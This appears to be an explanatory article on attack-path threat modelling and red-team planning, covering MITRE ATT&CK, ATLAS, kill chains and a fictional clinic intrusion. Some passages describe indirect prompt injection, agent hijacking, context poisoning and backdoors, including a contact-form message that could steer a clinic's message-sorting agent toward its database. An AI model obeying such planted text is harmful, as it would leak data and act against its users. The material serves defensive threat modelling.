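# Attack-path threat modelling and its use in red-team planning and test design

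## Threat models, tactics and attack paths

Threat modelling means working out what an attacker could do to a system and how its owners should respond, preferably before an attack. The result, a threat model, is a structured account of the system, those possible attacks, and the owners' responses.

Attack-path threat modelling maps attack paths, the ordered steps an attacker could take from a starting position to a final goal, where each step makes the next possible. An attacker who wants a company's customer records, for example, can seldom take them in one move. They get in somewhere unimportant, use that foothold to gain more access, and reach the records several steps later. For each step, the analyst asks what in the system's architecture makes it easier or harder, and the answers help decide what to repair and what to test. Security teams developed the method for ordinary computer networks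 and now also apply it to AI systems that attackers might target and to AI models that might carry out attacks themselves.

### The four questions

Much of the field organises its work around four questions. A team asks "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?", then asks how it will deal with those problems and, at the end, whether it did a good job. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why the wording is so plain and traces it to work between 2006 and 2014. Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, claims that the questions organise most modern threat modelling. He wrote them, so the claim is to be expected, but others have adopted them too. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, centres on nearly the same four. The Center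 for Threat-Informed Defense's guide, *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, also centres on them and applies them to a fictional ankle monitor that warns its wearer of a stroke.

Teams usually answer "What are we working on?" with a picture, most often a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's components, its data stores, the flows between them and the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line across which data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the line between the public internet and a company's web server. The picture should also show the assets, which are the things worth protecting, such as data, credentials or a function that has to keep running. Shostack accepts a whiteboard sketch in place of a data-flow diagram. He insists on the words "working on" rather than "building", because a team that asks what it is building tends to analyse the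 whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change.

The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that executives and engineers can both answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. Those who want more structure can use a prompt list such as STRIDE, which names six kinds of threat, or work through the stages of an attack in order.

The system's owners can reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. Sometimes it is sensible to drop a feature instead of repairing it. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never looks at again but has to guard.

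The Manifesto's last question asks whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack grants that this wording suits organisations that are just starting, but he thinks it takes attention off the long run, since it is hard to assess what good enough would be. He suggests that, over a longer period, teams can check whether penetration tests, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) turn up fewer or less severe problems. A threat model is in effect a set of predictions about where an attacker could go, and a test checks some of them.

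### A list of threats and a path through them

In this example, a small clinic has a web portal with a contact form that anyone can use. The database of patient records behind the portal accepts connections only from the portal's server and the laptop of the administrator who looks after everything. The records are the asset. One trust boundary runs between the internet and the portal, another around the database, and a third between the portal and the laptop, because the administrator reads the public's messages on the laptop. A review finds three weaknesses.

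| Where | Weakness | Why it looks minor by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Portal | The contact form accepts attachments of any type | The portal stores the files and never opens them |
| Laptop | The document viewer is several months behind on updates | Nobody can reach the laptop from the internet, and it holds no records |
| Database | The administrator needs only a password to log in, and the laptop remembers it | Only someone who already controls the laptop could use it |

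A reviewer who scores each row separately will put all three near the bottom, and each reason in the right-hand column is sound for its own row.

Taken in order, the rows describe a single attack. An outsider sends the clinic a message with a document that exploits the old flaw in the viewer. When the administrator opens it, the outsider gains control of the laptop. The laptop stores the database password, and the database accepts connections from it. Each weakness seemed tolerable on the assumption that the attacker lacked something, but the row above supplies it. Any one repair breaks this path. If the portal refuses the attachment, the document can't reach the laptop through it. If the viewer is up to date, opening the document does no harm. If the database also requires a physical security key, the password alone is not enough to get in.

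Real systems fail this way too. *Multi-Step Attack Vectors*, from the security-testing firm Praetorian, describes a device on which testers could run a few more commands than they should have, and could also reach an internal service that did not check who was sending it commands. The firm judged that none of its findings would have rated as particularly severe alone, but together they let the testers overwrite the device's stored credentials and take full control. A Microsoft (2017) forum post points out that a low risk on a web server and a low risk on a database server can add up to a high one, which companies will miss if they rank each entry separately in their risk register, the table in which they score their risks. Low risks add up only when one supplies what the other lacks, and a weakness that leads nowhere near an asset may deserve less attention than its score suggests.

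One reason people miss such combinations is that organisations divide the work between teams. In a larger clinic, separate teams would look after the portal, the laptops and the database, and each would see only its own row of the table. Shostack advises teams to concentrate on the part they are working on, since they can change it. He acknowledges that this can hide what he calls compositional threats, which appear only when somebody looks at the parts together. But he warns that as analysts take a larger view of a system, a smaller share of their findings can be acted on. This is a fair objection to attack-path modelling, which needs the larger view. A partial answer is to start from a few important assets and trace only the paths that lead to them.

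Blocking one step of an attack path stops that attempt, but the attacker can try again another way. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written at the American defence company Lockheed Martin, argues that an intruder has to get through every stage of an attack, so one obstacle anywhere stops it and attackers have no inherent advantage. In the paper's own example, defenders block a delivery in December and discover that it carried an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In March the same attacker returns with the same exploit in new packaging, delivered by a new route, and the defences that had worked at those stages fail. Some defence stops each attempt, but the defenders cannot count on it being the same one. Similarly, if the clinic's portal refuses attachments, the outsider can try emailing the document to the administrator.

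Repairing one weakness breaks one path, but others may remain. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* describes a company network where hundreds of people log on to one shared server, and an attacker who controls it can collect their credentials over time. Two of those people each have administrator rights on a different workstation, and each workstation exposes the account of someone who administers the network's most valuable machine. Closing either route leaves the other open. Both routes include the shared server, which makes it a choke point, a step that many or all paths to a goal must pass through. The article claims more broadly that a machine is only as safe as the machines from which people administer it. The clinic's database is therefore only about as well protected as a laptop with an old document viewer, however well the clinic guards the database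 itself.

The same article gives some reason to think the work is worthwhile, since defenders can have full information about their own network, while an attacker has to discover it piece by piece. But defenders may not have full information in practice, and the article warns against relying on incomplete inventories and outdated diagrams.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Analysts need common names for attack steps to compare paths across systems. The standard vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes this behaviour at three main levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage (the "why"). A technique is a way of achieving the tactic (the "how"). A procedure is the specific way a real attacker has carried out a technique,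 down to the tools used.

In the clinic example, the outsider sends the document to gain initial access, a foothold inside the clinic's systems. When the document opens, the tactic is execution, which means running the attacker's own code. Stealing the saved password serves the tactic of credential access, and the technique is to take credentials stored on a machine. The example has no procedure because the clinic is imaginary. If a criminal group had robbed a real clinic this way, its procedure would be exactly what it did on the laptop. The levels do not nest perfectly, because one technique can serve several tactics and one procedure can combine several techniques.

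Tactics also have no fixed order. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, attackers' goals change during an operation, and a single intrusion may not include every tactic. A list of tactics therefore doesn't define a path, because the order of the steps depends on the system under analysis. Credential access precedes entry to the clinic's database because the database requires a password. If it didn't, the path would not need that step.

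### What different tests try to learn

People use "penetration test" and "red teaming" loosely, and the difference matters for planning, since each kind of test answers its own question.

In a penetration test, as defined in the glossary entry *penetration testing* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. According to a NIST requirement in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, such a test can establish how well a system resists attackers within limits of time, resources and skill, so two weeks without a break-in is weak evidence of whether it would withstand an attacker who has a year. Penetration testers already think in paths to some extent. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, most of these tests look for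 combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. At the clinic, the testers would report which of the three weaknesses they exploited and how far that got them.

A red-team exercise tests the organisation. The red team attacks with the owner's permission and pursues a goal that a real attacker might have. NIST's *red team exercise* defines the exercise as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. Strom and colleagues add that the team tries to reach its objective without being detected. The clinic would learn whether somebody could steal its records before the staff noticed, which depends on people and alarms as much as on software. It would not get a full list of its flaws, because a team that has found one good path has little reason to look for the rest. Red-team exercises and penetration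 tests overlap, and NIST's guide lists the defenders' ability to detect and respond among the things a penetration test can show.

In adversary emulation, testers copy the known behaviour of a particular attacker. If a criminal group had been robbing clinics, testers at a clinic would carry out the techniques in published reports on that group one by one, to see where the clinic detects or stops them. Strom and colleagues distinguish this from red teaming, which they define as making no use of intelligence about known attackers. This distinction is stricter than it needs to be, because an emulation team also attacks with permission and towards a realistic goal, and one can regard emulation as a kind of red teaming. The weakness of emulation is that good results against a known group do not show how the clinic would fare against new attackers.

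A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers run in the same way on many subjects to compare them. In AI security, the subject is usually a model or a system that contains one. A benchmark can show that one model resists a certain kind of attack more often than another, but not, by itself, that a particular clinic is safe with either model, because the tasks do not test the clinic's architecture.

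### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are software functions the model can call to, for example, read a file, search the web or send an email. Agents add another weakness, prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term agent hijacking for indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions its user did not intend. According to MeriTalk's summary of a 2025 NIST report, the underlying cause is that these systems do not properly separate data from instructions. If the clinic's administrator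 installs an agent on the laptop to sort messages from the contact form, the outsider may no longer need the old document viewer. An ordinary message might be enough if the agent treats its text as an instruction and has tools that reach the database.

### Where the ideas came from

Edward Amoroso proposed "threat trees" in 1994, and Microsoft engineers were writing about threats to their products by 1999. That December, *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a diagram similar to Amoroso's, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching below. Lockheed Martin's kill chain, the ordered stages on which Hutchins and colleagues base their argument, followed in 2011.

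ATT&CK grew out of adversary emulation. From 2010, MITRE's researchers staged attacks in a closely monitored part of their own corporate network to see how well they could detect intruders who were already inside. They needed a common way to describe what real attackers did, so they built the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013. They released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

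The counterpart for AI came five years later. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October, developed with MITRE and eleven other organisations. In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses had said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix used the layout of ATT&CK so that security analysts would not have to learn a new one. Its developers were already thinking about attack paths, having found that attackers combine ordinary methods such as phishing with attacks on the model itself, and that stealing a model tends to be a step towards evading it later. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* reports that a second version appeared in spring 2021, renamed ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems).

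## Catalogues of what attackers try to achieve

An analyst who traces attack paths from memory tends to find the attacks they already had in mind. A published list of attacker goals helps because the analyst has to consider each goal in turn. Some lists put the goals in a fixed order and others don't, which affects what an analyst can conclude from them.

### The kill chain

Lockheed Martin's kill chain divides an intrusion into seven stages, and the attacker has to finish each one before starting the next. The clinic attack fits these stages if the outsider also leaves a remote-access program on the laptop.

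| Stage | What the attacker does | In the clinic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches a target | Finds the contact form and learns who reads the messages |
| Weaponisation | Packs an exploit and malicious software into something deliverable | Builds a document that exploits the old viewer |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target | Sends the document through the form |
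| Exploitation | Triggers the flaw so that the attacker's code runs | Waits for the administrator to open the document |
| Installation | Leaves software behind that keeps the access open | Puts the remote-access program on the laptop |
| Command and control | Communicates with the compromised machine | Sends instructions to the program from outside |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the intrusion was for | Takes the saved password, logs in to the database and copies the records |

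Hutchins and colleagues intended defenders to use these stages for planning. For each stage, defenders list in a table the ways they could detect, block, disrupt or deceive the intruder. An empty row marks a stage where they have no defence.

Their argument that one working defence stops an attempt fails if the attacker can skip stages. Suppose the clinic let its administrator log in to the laptop from home, and an outsider bought the password from a criminal. The outsider could log in without building a document, delivering it, exploiting a flaw or installing anything, so the clinic's defences at those four stages would make no difference.

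The kill chain is usually criticised as too linear and too concerned with malware crossing a perimeter, the boundary between an organisation's network and the outside world. Its last stage is also very broad. The other six stages describe how the outsider gets a program onto one laptop and keeps in touch with it. The remembered password, which turned the laptop into a route to the records, has no stage of its own. Strom and colleagues make a similar point about high-level models in general, which they find useful for understanding an attacker's broad goals but poor at showing individual actions and how they relate to one another.

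The security specialist Paul Pols first published the Unified Kill Chain in 2017 to answer these objections. He combined Lockheed Martin's stages with ATT&CK's tactics and compared the result with attacks by a commercial red team and by APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. His model has 18 phases, grouped into getting in, moving through the network and acting on the final goal. Attackers may skip, repeat or reorder phases.

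This describes real intrusions better, but unlike the kill chain, it doesn't imply that blocking any one phase will stop the attack, because an attacker may be able to skip that phase. Defenders therefore have to work out which steps an attacker cannot avoid in their own system. They also have to do this when they use the kill chains that security companies have since written for AI.

### How ATT&CK is built

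ATT&CK's enterprise version, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, and MITRE defines each by what the attacker is trying to do.

| Tactic | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information for planning the operation |
| Resource Development | Resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | A way into the network |
| Execution | To run malicious code |
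| Persistence | To keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | To hide, or to look like normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | To break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Account names and passwords |
| Discovery | To understand the environment |
| Lateral Movement | To move through the environment |
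| Collection | To gather data that serves the goal |
| Command and Control | To communicate with compromised systems and control them |
| Exfiltration | To steal data |
| Impact | To manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

ATT&CK's main table, the matrix, gives each tactic a column and lists the techniques beneath it. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as tags, which they attach to a technique according to what it can achieve. Many intrusions move through the columns roughly from left to right, but the order is not fixed. In the Execution tactic, for example, attackers run code when they first get in and may do so again on each machine they reach afterwards. MITRE nevertheless regards ATT&CK and the kill chain as complementary.

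The same action can fall under different tactics depending on its purpose. Deleting files counts as hiding if the intruder wants to remove evidence, but as impact if the aim is to stop the clinic working. An analyst therefore has to know what the attacker gains from a step to label it and to connect it to the next one.

Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific ways of carrying them out. For example, extracting credentials from an operating system is a technique, and its sub-techniques cover the different places an attacker can extract them from. MITRE added this level in 2020 because some techniques were very broad while others covered a single narrow behaviour. According to MITRE (2020), the change reduced 266 techniques to 156, with 272 sub-techniques. Each sub-technique has only one parent, but it need not serve every tactic that the parent serves. Some techniques,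 such as intercepting two-factor authentication codes, have no sub-techniques.

Unlike procedures, sub-techniques are still categories, and one procedure can fall under several of them. In an example from Strom and colleagues, APT28 uses a Windows scripting tool to insert code into a running process and then reads credentials from the computer's memory. This procedure falls under three separate entries. Two test teams can therefore both report testing the same technique after doing quite different things.

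MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, the enterprise catalogue now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, along with entries for 178 attacker groups, 57 campaigns and 842 pieces of software. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own catalogues, with 12 tactics each.

### What evidence admits an entry

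ATT&CK's appeal is that it describes things attackers really do, but its rules don't always require a report that an attacker has used a technique. Strom and colleagues set out four kinds of evidence for admitting one. The most straightforward is a public report that an attacker has used the technique. MITRE also accepts private reports, provided the technique itself is publicly known. It may admit behaviour that attackers are probably using but few people report, perhaps because a report would reveal how somebody found out. Finally, it admits some behaviour with no reported use, such as a method that red teams have published, if the method is useful and attackers seem likely to adopt it.

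MITRE has stricter standards for what it records about named groups. Each technique it attributes to a group should have a public reference, and MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material. Its reviewers ask whether a source has been reliable before, whether it states its evidence and its gaps, and whether other sources agree.

This makes the records traceable but biases them towards what people publish. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and that there are fewer reports of persistent attackers on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows, so MITRE sometimes accepts more general evidence for those systems. A technique with a long list of examples may be very common, or it may be one that security companies happen to notice and write about. The number of examples is therefore not a sound basis for assigning a probability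 to a step in an attack path.

### Why MITRE split Defense Evasion

MITRE revises the tactics too. The original ATT&CK treated collecting data as part of exfiltration. MITRE later separated the two because an attacker may gather data well before removing it, and each action gives defenders a chance to detect the attack. In version 19, released in April 2026, MITRE made a larger change by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

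D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, a security company's account of a conference talk by MITRE's Cat Self, gives two reasons for deprecating Defense Evasion. The tactic had grown to more than 45 techniques and become a "dumping ground" for many kinds of behaviour. It also did not fit the definition of a tactic, because attackers try to evade defences throughout an attack, usually to achieve some other goal. The second reason is not entirely convincing, because attackers also try to stay hidden throughout an attack, yet Stealth is now a tactic.

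A better practical argument for the split is that the two tactics call for different defences and different tests. If the outsider disguises the remote-access program as ordinary software, the clinic's antivirus is still running, and a tester can check whether it detects the program. If the outsider switches the antivirus off, the clinic needs another way to detect that it has stopped running. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as this kind of direct interference with defensive systems.

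### What a new version does to an old threat model

Labels in threat models that predate version 19 may now mean something else, although renaming a tactic does not change any attack path.

One reason is that Stealth now has the identifier TA0005, which used to belong to Defense Evasion, as Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains. Suppose the clinic's 2025 threat model includes a step in which the outsider turns off the laptop's antivirus, labelled TA0005. A reader who looks up that label now will find Stealth, although the step belongs under Defense Impairment (TA0112). Elastic sells software that searches for signs of attack, and its users have the same problem with past alerts. Each alert keeps its original label, so a search for TA0005 can return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth ones.

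A team also can't fix this by replacing every old label with one of the two new ones, because MITRE moved some techniques to other tactics, such as Execution and Lateral Movement. Elastic tells its users to update the techniques whose identifiers changed, then decide for each remaining rule whether the behaviour avoids detection or disables a defence. Anyone revising a threat model has to make the same judgement, which is easier if the original author wrote down why the attacker took each step.

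The date on an entry can also mislead readers about when ATT&CK first covered a behaviour. MITRE created the entry *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) in April, but according to Elastic, it combines techniques that ATT&CK already contained under other identifiers. Its examples go back to a 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity system.

A team can avoid most of this confusion by writing the ATT&CK version next to its labels. MITRE keeps copies of earlier releases, and its downloadable data still includes retired entries that no longer appear in the matrix. Comparing results over time is harder. If the clinic had reported in 2025 that it tested half of the Defense Evasion techniques, no single figure in version 19 would correspond to that.

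### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

ATLAS uses the same structure for attacks on AI systems. Many of its tactics share names with ATT&CK's, because someone who wants to steal a model may still have to break into a network and move through it. It also has two tactics that ATT&CK lacks.

The first is AI Model Access, in which the attacker wants some way to reach the model. The attacker could obtain a full copy, send queries through a programming interface, or use a product that contains the model. Gaining access to an ordinary network usually means getting past some defence, but every customer of an AI system may already have access to the model. If the clinic uses an agent to sort its messages, anyone who can send the clinic a message has limited access to the model.

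The second, AI Attack Staging, covers preparing an attack for a particular model. An attacker might train a stand-in model to practise on, craft inputs that mislead the real one, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a certain input triggers. Much of this work can happen on the attacker's own computers. A path through an AI system can therefore include steps that the system's owner cannot detect, so the owner has to concentrate on the steps before and after them.

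Researchers have shown many attacks on AI systems that nobody has reported in a real incident, so ATLAS gives its techniques a maturity level. A feasible technique has worked in research, and a demonstrated one has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. The highest level, realized, means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets people sort the matrix by maturity.

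ATT&CK entries rest on a similar mixture of evidence, but a reader has to open each one to see how much there is. The levels help in judging a whole path. If attackers have used three of its steps in real incidents and the fourth has only worked in a laboratory, the path is still partly conjecture. A technique may have a low level because attackers have not needed it yet or because nobody has reported its use, so a low level does not mean that the technique is difficult.

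Since late 2025, MITRE has added several techniques for attacks on AI agents. One is poisoning an agent's context, which means planting text in its memory or in a conversation so that the text keeps influencing what the agent does. Others include changing an agent's configuration and getting it to send data out through its own tools. These techniques depend on things a language model alone does not have, such as stored settings and the ability to act.

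Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and more than 20 new case studies, across all of ATLAS from a phase of joint work with companies that ended with the April 2026 update. MITRE has started to publish rapid response reports on new incidents, and has used ATLAS to trace attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, so totals go out of date quickly, and a threat model that uses ATLAS should state which release it uses.

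### Classifying attacks without ordering them

Another MITRE catalogue, CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification), lists ways of exploiting software weaknesses and groups them by mechanism, such as injecting unexpected data or abusing an existing function.

SQL injection shows how CAPEC differs from ATT&CK. An attacker enters database commands into a web form, and badly written software passes them to the database. CAPEC has an entry for SQL injection, which helps developers understand and prevent the attack. Strom and colleagues considered making it a separate technique in ATT&CK, but decided to treat it as one way of exploiting a public-facing application. An attacker would mostly use it to get in, and its variations do not call for fundamentally different defences. A reviewer could use CAPEC to check the clinic's contact form for particular flaws, and ATT&CK to consider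 what an attacker would do after exploiting one.

NIST's draft Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks on AI by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft builds on an earlier NIST series and came out for public comment on 9 November 2026.

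The stages in NIST's draft are stages in the life of the AI system, not steps in an attack. Corrupting a model's training data, for example, happens early in the model's life but may come late in an attack, after the intruder has broken into a company's network to reach the data. The draft's other categories fit attack paths more directly. A path needs a starting position, which an analyst can describe by stating what the attacker knows and can do. The tactics in ATT&CK and ATLAS do not specify this.

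### Do catalogues lag behind attackers?

The main objection to working from ATT&CK or ATLAS is that they record past behaviour and so will miss new attacks. MITRE has given several replies of varying strength.

MITRE sometimes includes techniques before they have been seen in an attack. It draws these from published research that is close to what attackers already do, because attackers often adopt new techniques quickly. This helps with methods that researchers publish before attackers adopt them, but not with methods that attackers invent and keep secret.

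MITRE also updates the catalogues regularly, with two main ATT&CK releases a year and an additional, smaller one in August 2026. Version 20 added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. So MITRE does add new kinds of attack, though in this case only after the breach had happened. The enterprise catalogue grew by only five techniques and four sub-techniques overall between versions 19 and 20. Attackers may mostly reuse old methods, or MITRE may be slow to record new ones, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

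A third reply is that attackers' goals change much more slowly than their methods, which is why Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay relatively static. This is mostly right. The growth from 9 tactics in 2015 to 15 now comes partly from dividing existing ones. But the Impact tactic is an exception. MITRE added it only in 2019, more than three years after the attack on Ukraine's electricity system cut off people's power. Until then, ATT&CK had concentrated on the theft of information and did not cover attacks that disrupt or destroy, so its tactics would not have prompted an analyst in 2016 to ask about sabotage.

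When an analyst is tracing paths, a missing technique matters less than a missing tactic, because the analyst can still ask how an attacker would achieve the tactic and answer with a method that no catalogue lists. Someone who asks how an outsider could gain initial access to the clinic can think of a message that misleads the administrator's agent, whether or not ATLAS has an entry for it. The lag matters more to a team that treats the catalogue as a checklist and stops once every box is ticked. Strom and colleagues warn against this and call full coverage unrealistic. Some entries are also routine tasks for administrators, such as looking up a computer's network settings, and an alarm for each would be useless.

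MITRE depends on others to share what they see, so faster releases will not make up for incidents that nobody discloses. The companies that run AI models hold some of the relevant evidence on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mapped the activity of banned accounts to ATT&CK, which is one way such evidence can reach analysts elsewhere.

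## Taking a system through the tactics one by one

To find attack paths in a system, an analyst goes through the tactics one at a time and asks where in the system's diagram an attacker could achieve each one.

### What to record for each tactic

Each answer becomes a table entry that records the place in the diagram, the position the attacker needs first, the features of the system that make the step easier or harder, and the position the attacker has afterwards. A position is whatever the attacker can use at that point, such as a machine they control, a password they know or a network they can reach. Two entries join when one gives the attacker the position needed for the other.

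These are the entries for five tactics at the clinic with the web portal.

| Tactic | Where | Position needed | What makes it easier | What makes it harder | Position gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Contact form, then the messages on the laptop | An internet connection | The form accepts any attachment | Nobody can connect to the laptop directly from the internet | A document waiting on the laptop |
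| Execution | Document viewer | A document waiting on the laptop | The viewer is months out of date | The administrator may not open the document | Code running under the administrator's account |
| Credential Access | Saved passwords on the laptop | Code running under the administrator's account | The laptop remembers the database password | Nothing | The database password |
| Lateral Movement | Connection from the laptop to the database | Code running on the laptop, and the database password | A password is enough to log in | The database accepts connections only from the laptop and the portal's server | A database session as the administrator |
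| Collection | Patient records | A database session as the administrator | The administrator can read every record | Nothing | A copy of the records |

The path runs down the table, from an internet connection to a copy of the records. In a larger table, working backwards from the asset is often quicker. The analyst looks for an entry that yields a database session, then for entries that yield its prerequisites, and can ignore any entry the search doesn't reach.

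The attacker can make the Lateral Movement step only with both the database password and a machine the database accepts connections from. An outsider who buys the password from a criminal can't use it at home, because the database would refuse the connection. The assumption here is that the outsider still controls the laptop when they find the password, since attackers usually keep earlier positions as they gain new ones. That assumption fails if the clinic notices the intrusion and disconnects the laptop.

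Analysts need to describe an attacker's position precisely, because "access to the laptop" could mean holding it, having an account on it, or running code on it. Suppose the viewer opened documents in a sandbox, a compartment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. The outsider's code would run on the laptop but could not read the saved passwords, so the Execution entry would no longer lead directly to the Credential Access entry. The outsider would first have to escape the sandbox, which would give the clinic another place to stop the attack.

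A full table covers every tactic, though some tactics have several entries and others have only a note explaining why the attacker doesn't need them. For example, emailing the document to the administrator is a second entry under Initial Access. It gives the outsider the same position as the contact form does, so the analyst can join it to the rest of the path without further work. The outsider doesn't need Privilege Escalation, because the administrator's account already has enough permissions.

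Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends that teams keep a similar record of who the attacker is, the attack's preconditions, what the attacker does and how it affects assets and users. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues mention in *Threat Modeling* that people sometimes describe attacks formally as sets of preconditions and postconditions, which is the same idea as positions needed and gained.

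### MITRE's process on a fictional medical device

*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) applies a longer process to AMPS, the fictional ankle monitor that warns its wearer of a stroke. The device comes from MITRE's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which grew out of training sessions MITRE ran with Shostack and others for the US Food and Drug Administration. AMPS works with an app on the patient's phone and uploads its readings to a cloud service each day. It also collects the patient's location to guide an emergency response.

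The team starts with the system's purpose, then identifies the tasks that serve it, the functions that carry out each task, and the components and data flows those functions depend on. A component is a good candidate for a critical asset if several functions share it or if its failure would stop a task. The AMPS cloud service qualifies because the manufacturer needs it to track the patient's risk of stroke and to share the data. Schechter and colleagues suggest finding people who understand the system by imagining a crisis and asking whom the team would call.

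This identifies what the system depends on, which can differ from what an attacker depends on. The clinic's portal could run for days without the administrator's laptop, and the laptop holds no records, so a team might well leave it off the list. Tracing positions back from the database would add it.

Next, the team brainstorms an attack tree. The theft of location data goes at the top, and the ways an attacker could achieve it go below, divided into smaller goals. The attacker needs only one of the goals under an OR, but all of the goals under an AND. The team collects ideas from colleagues, academic papers, conference talks and EMB3D, MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices. The branches include attacks on the device, the patient's web portal and the cloud platform, Microsoft Azure. The team does not yet judge how likely each attack is.

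In the critical-path analysis that follows, the team matches the branches to the data-flow diagram. It checks which steps must happen and in what order, whether each step is still possible on the actual components, and which components several attacks share. Much of this work is the same as joining entries in a table, but the process doesn't separately record the position before and after each step.

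The team then translates the steps into ATT&CK techniques. In one branch, the attacker reaches the location data through the patient's web portal. The team imagines the attacker stealing the patient's login details and matches this to Browser Session Hijacking (T1185), which is a different attack. A hijacker takes over a session that the patient has already opened, so they need some control of the patient's browser but not the password. A login code sent to the patient's phone might stop a thief who has only the password, but it would do little against a hijacker. A table of positions would make the difference obvious. Some steps match no technique, and Schechter and colleagues keep those in the tree.

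### Adding evidence about real attacks

The tree contains only what the team has thought of or read about, so the team compares it with techniques that attackers have used. It does this with ATT&CK Navigator, a tool that highlights chosen techniques on the ATT&CK matrix, and builds up four layers. For the Azure branch of the AMPS tree, the layers are:

| Layer | What the team chose | How it chose |
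|---|---|---|
| Platform | Azure AD, Microsoft's service for accounts and logins | Filtered the matrix by platform |
| Threat actor | FIN7, a criminal group | Searched ATT&CK's groups for "medical" |
| Software | ROADTools, a tool for Azure | Searched ATT&CK's software for "Azure" |
| Campaign | C0014 | Looked for campaigns related to healthcare |

Schechter and colleagues recommend that every team include at least the platform layer. They admit that many teams would consider C0014 too old to be relevant. The techniques in these layers need not come from thefts of location data, because intruders often go through one company to reach its partners or customers.

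The team's final list has 29 techniques. Nine appear in both the tree and the evidence, 17 only in the tree and 3 only in the evidence. One of those three is flooding a user with login requests, which the team can now consider adding to the tree.

The 17 techniques without evidence include Data from Cloud Storage, which an attacker would use to take the location data from the cloud. Attackers may well have used it elsewhere. The gap probably arose because the team filtered for Azure AD, which handles logins and does not store patient data, so the layer has no techniques for stealing stored files. Before treating such a gap as reassuring, a team should check whether its search could have found the technique.

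### Scoring the techniques

Schechter and colleagues then score each technique on theory and on evidence. A technique can earn up to seven points for theory, for example if researchers have demonstrated it, if tools for it are public, if it gives access to a critical asset, or if it occurs at a choke point. It can earn up to six for evidence, for example if a group that targets the industry has used it, or if it appeared in a campaign against the industry in the past 90 days. Each point counts equally unless the team decides otherwise. Techniques that score high on both get high priority, and those that score high on only one get medium priority.

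The first example is stealing data from AMPS over Bluetooth. Researchers have published demonstration code for SweynTooth, a set of flaws in Bluetooth chips, and the connection between the device and the phone crosses a trust boundary. The technique gets six of the seven theory points. The seventh is doubtful because an attacker could also get the data through the patient's online account, so the technique may not be a choke point in the tree. It gets only one of the five evidence points (this example uses five instead of six) because attackers have used Bluetooth flaws, but groups that target healthcare generally have not. Its priority is therefore medium.

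Nine Azure techniques appear in both the tree and the evidence. Stealing an application's access token scores 7 for theory and 3 for evidence. Using valid accounts and guessing passwords by brute force each score 6 and 3, modifying the authentication process scores 7 and 2, and the other five score no more than 4 and 2. Schechter and colleagues advise teams to score everything, but they leave the remaining 20 techniques, including the theft from cloud storage, unscored to keep the example short.

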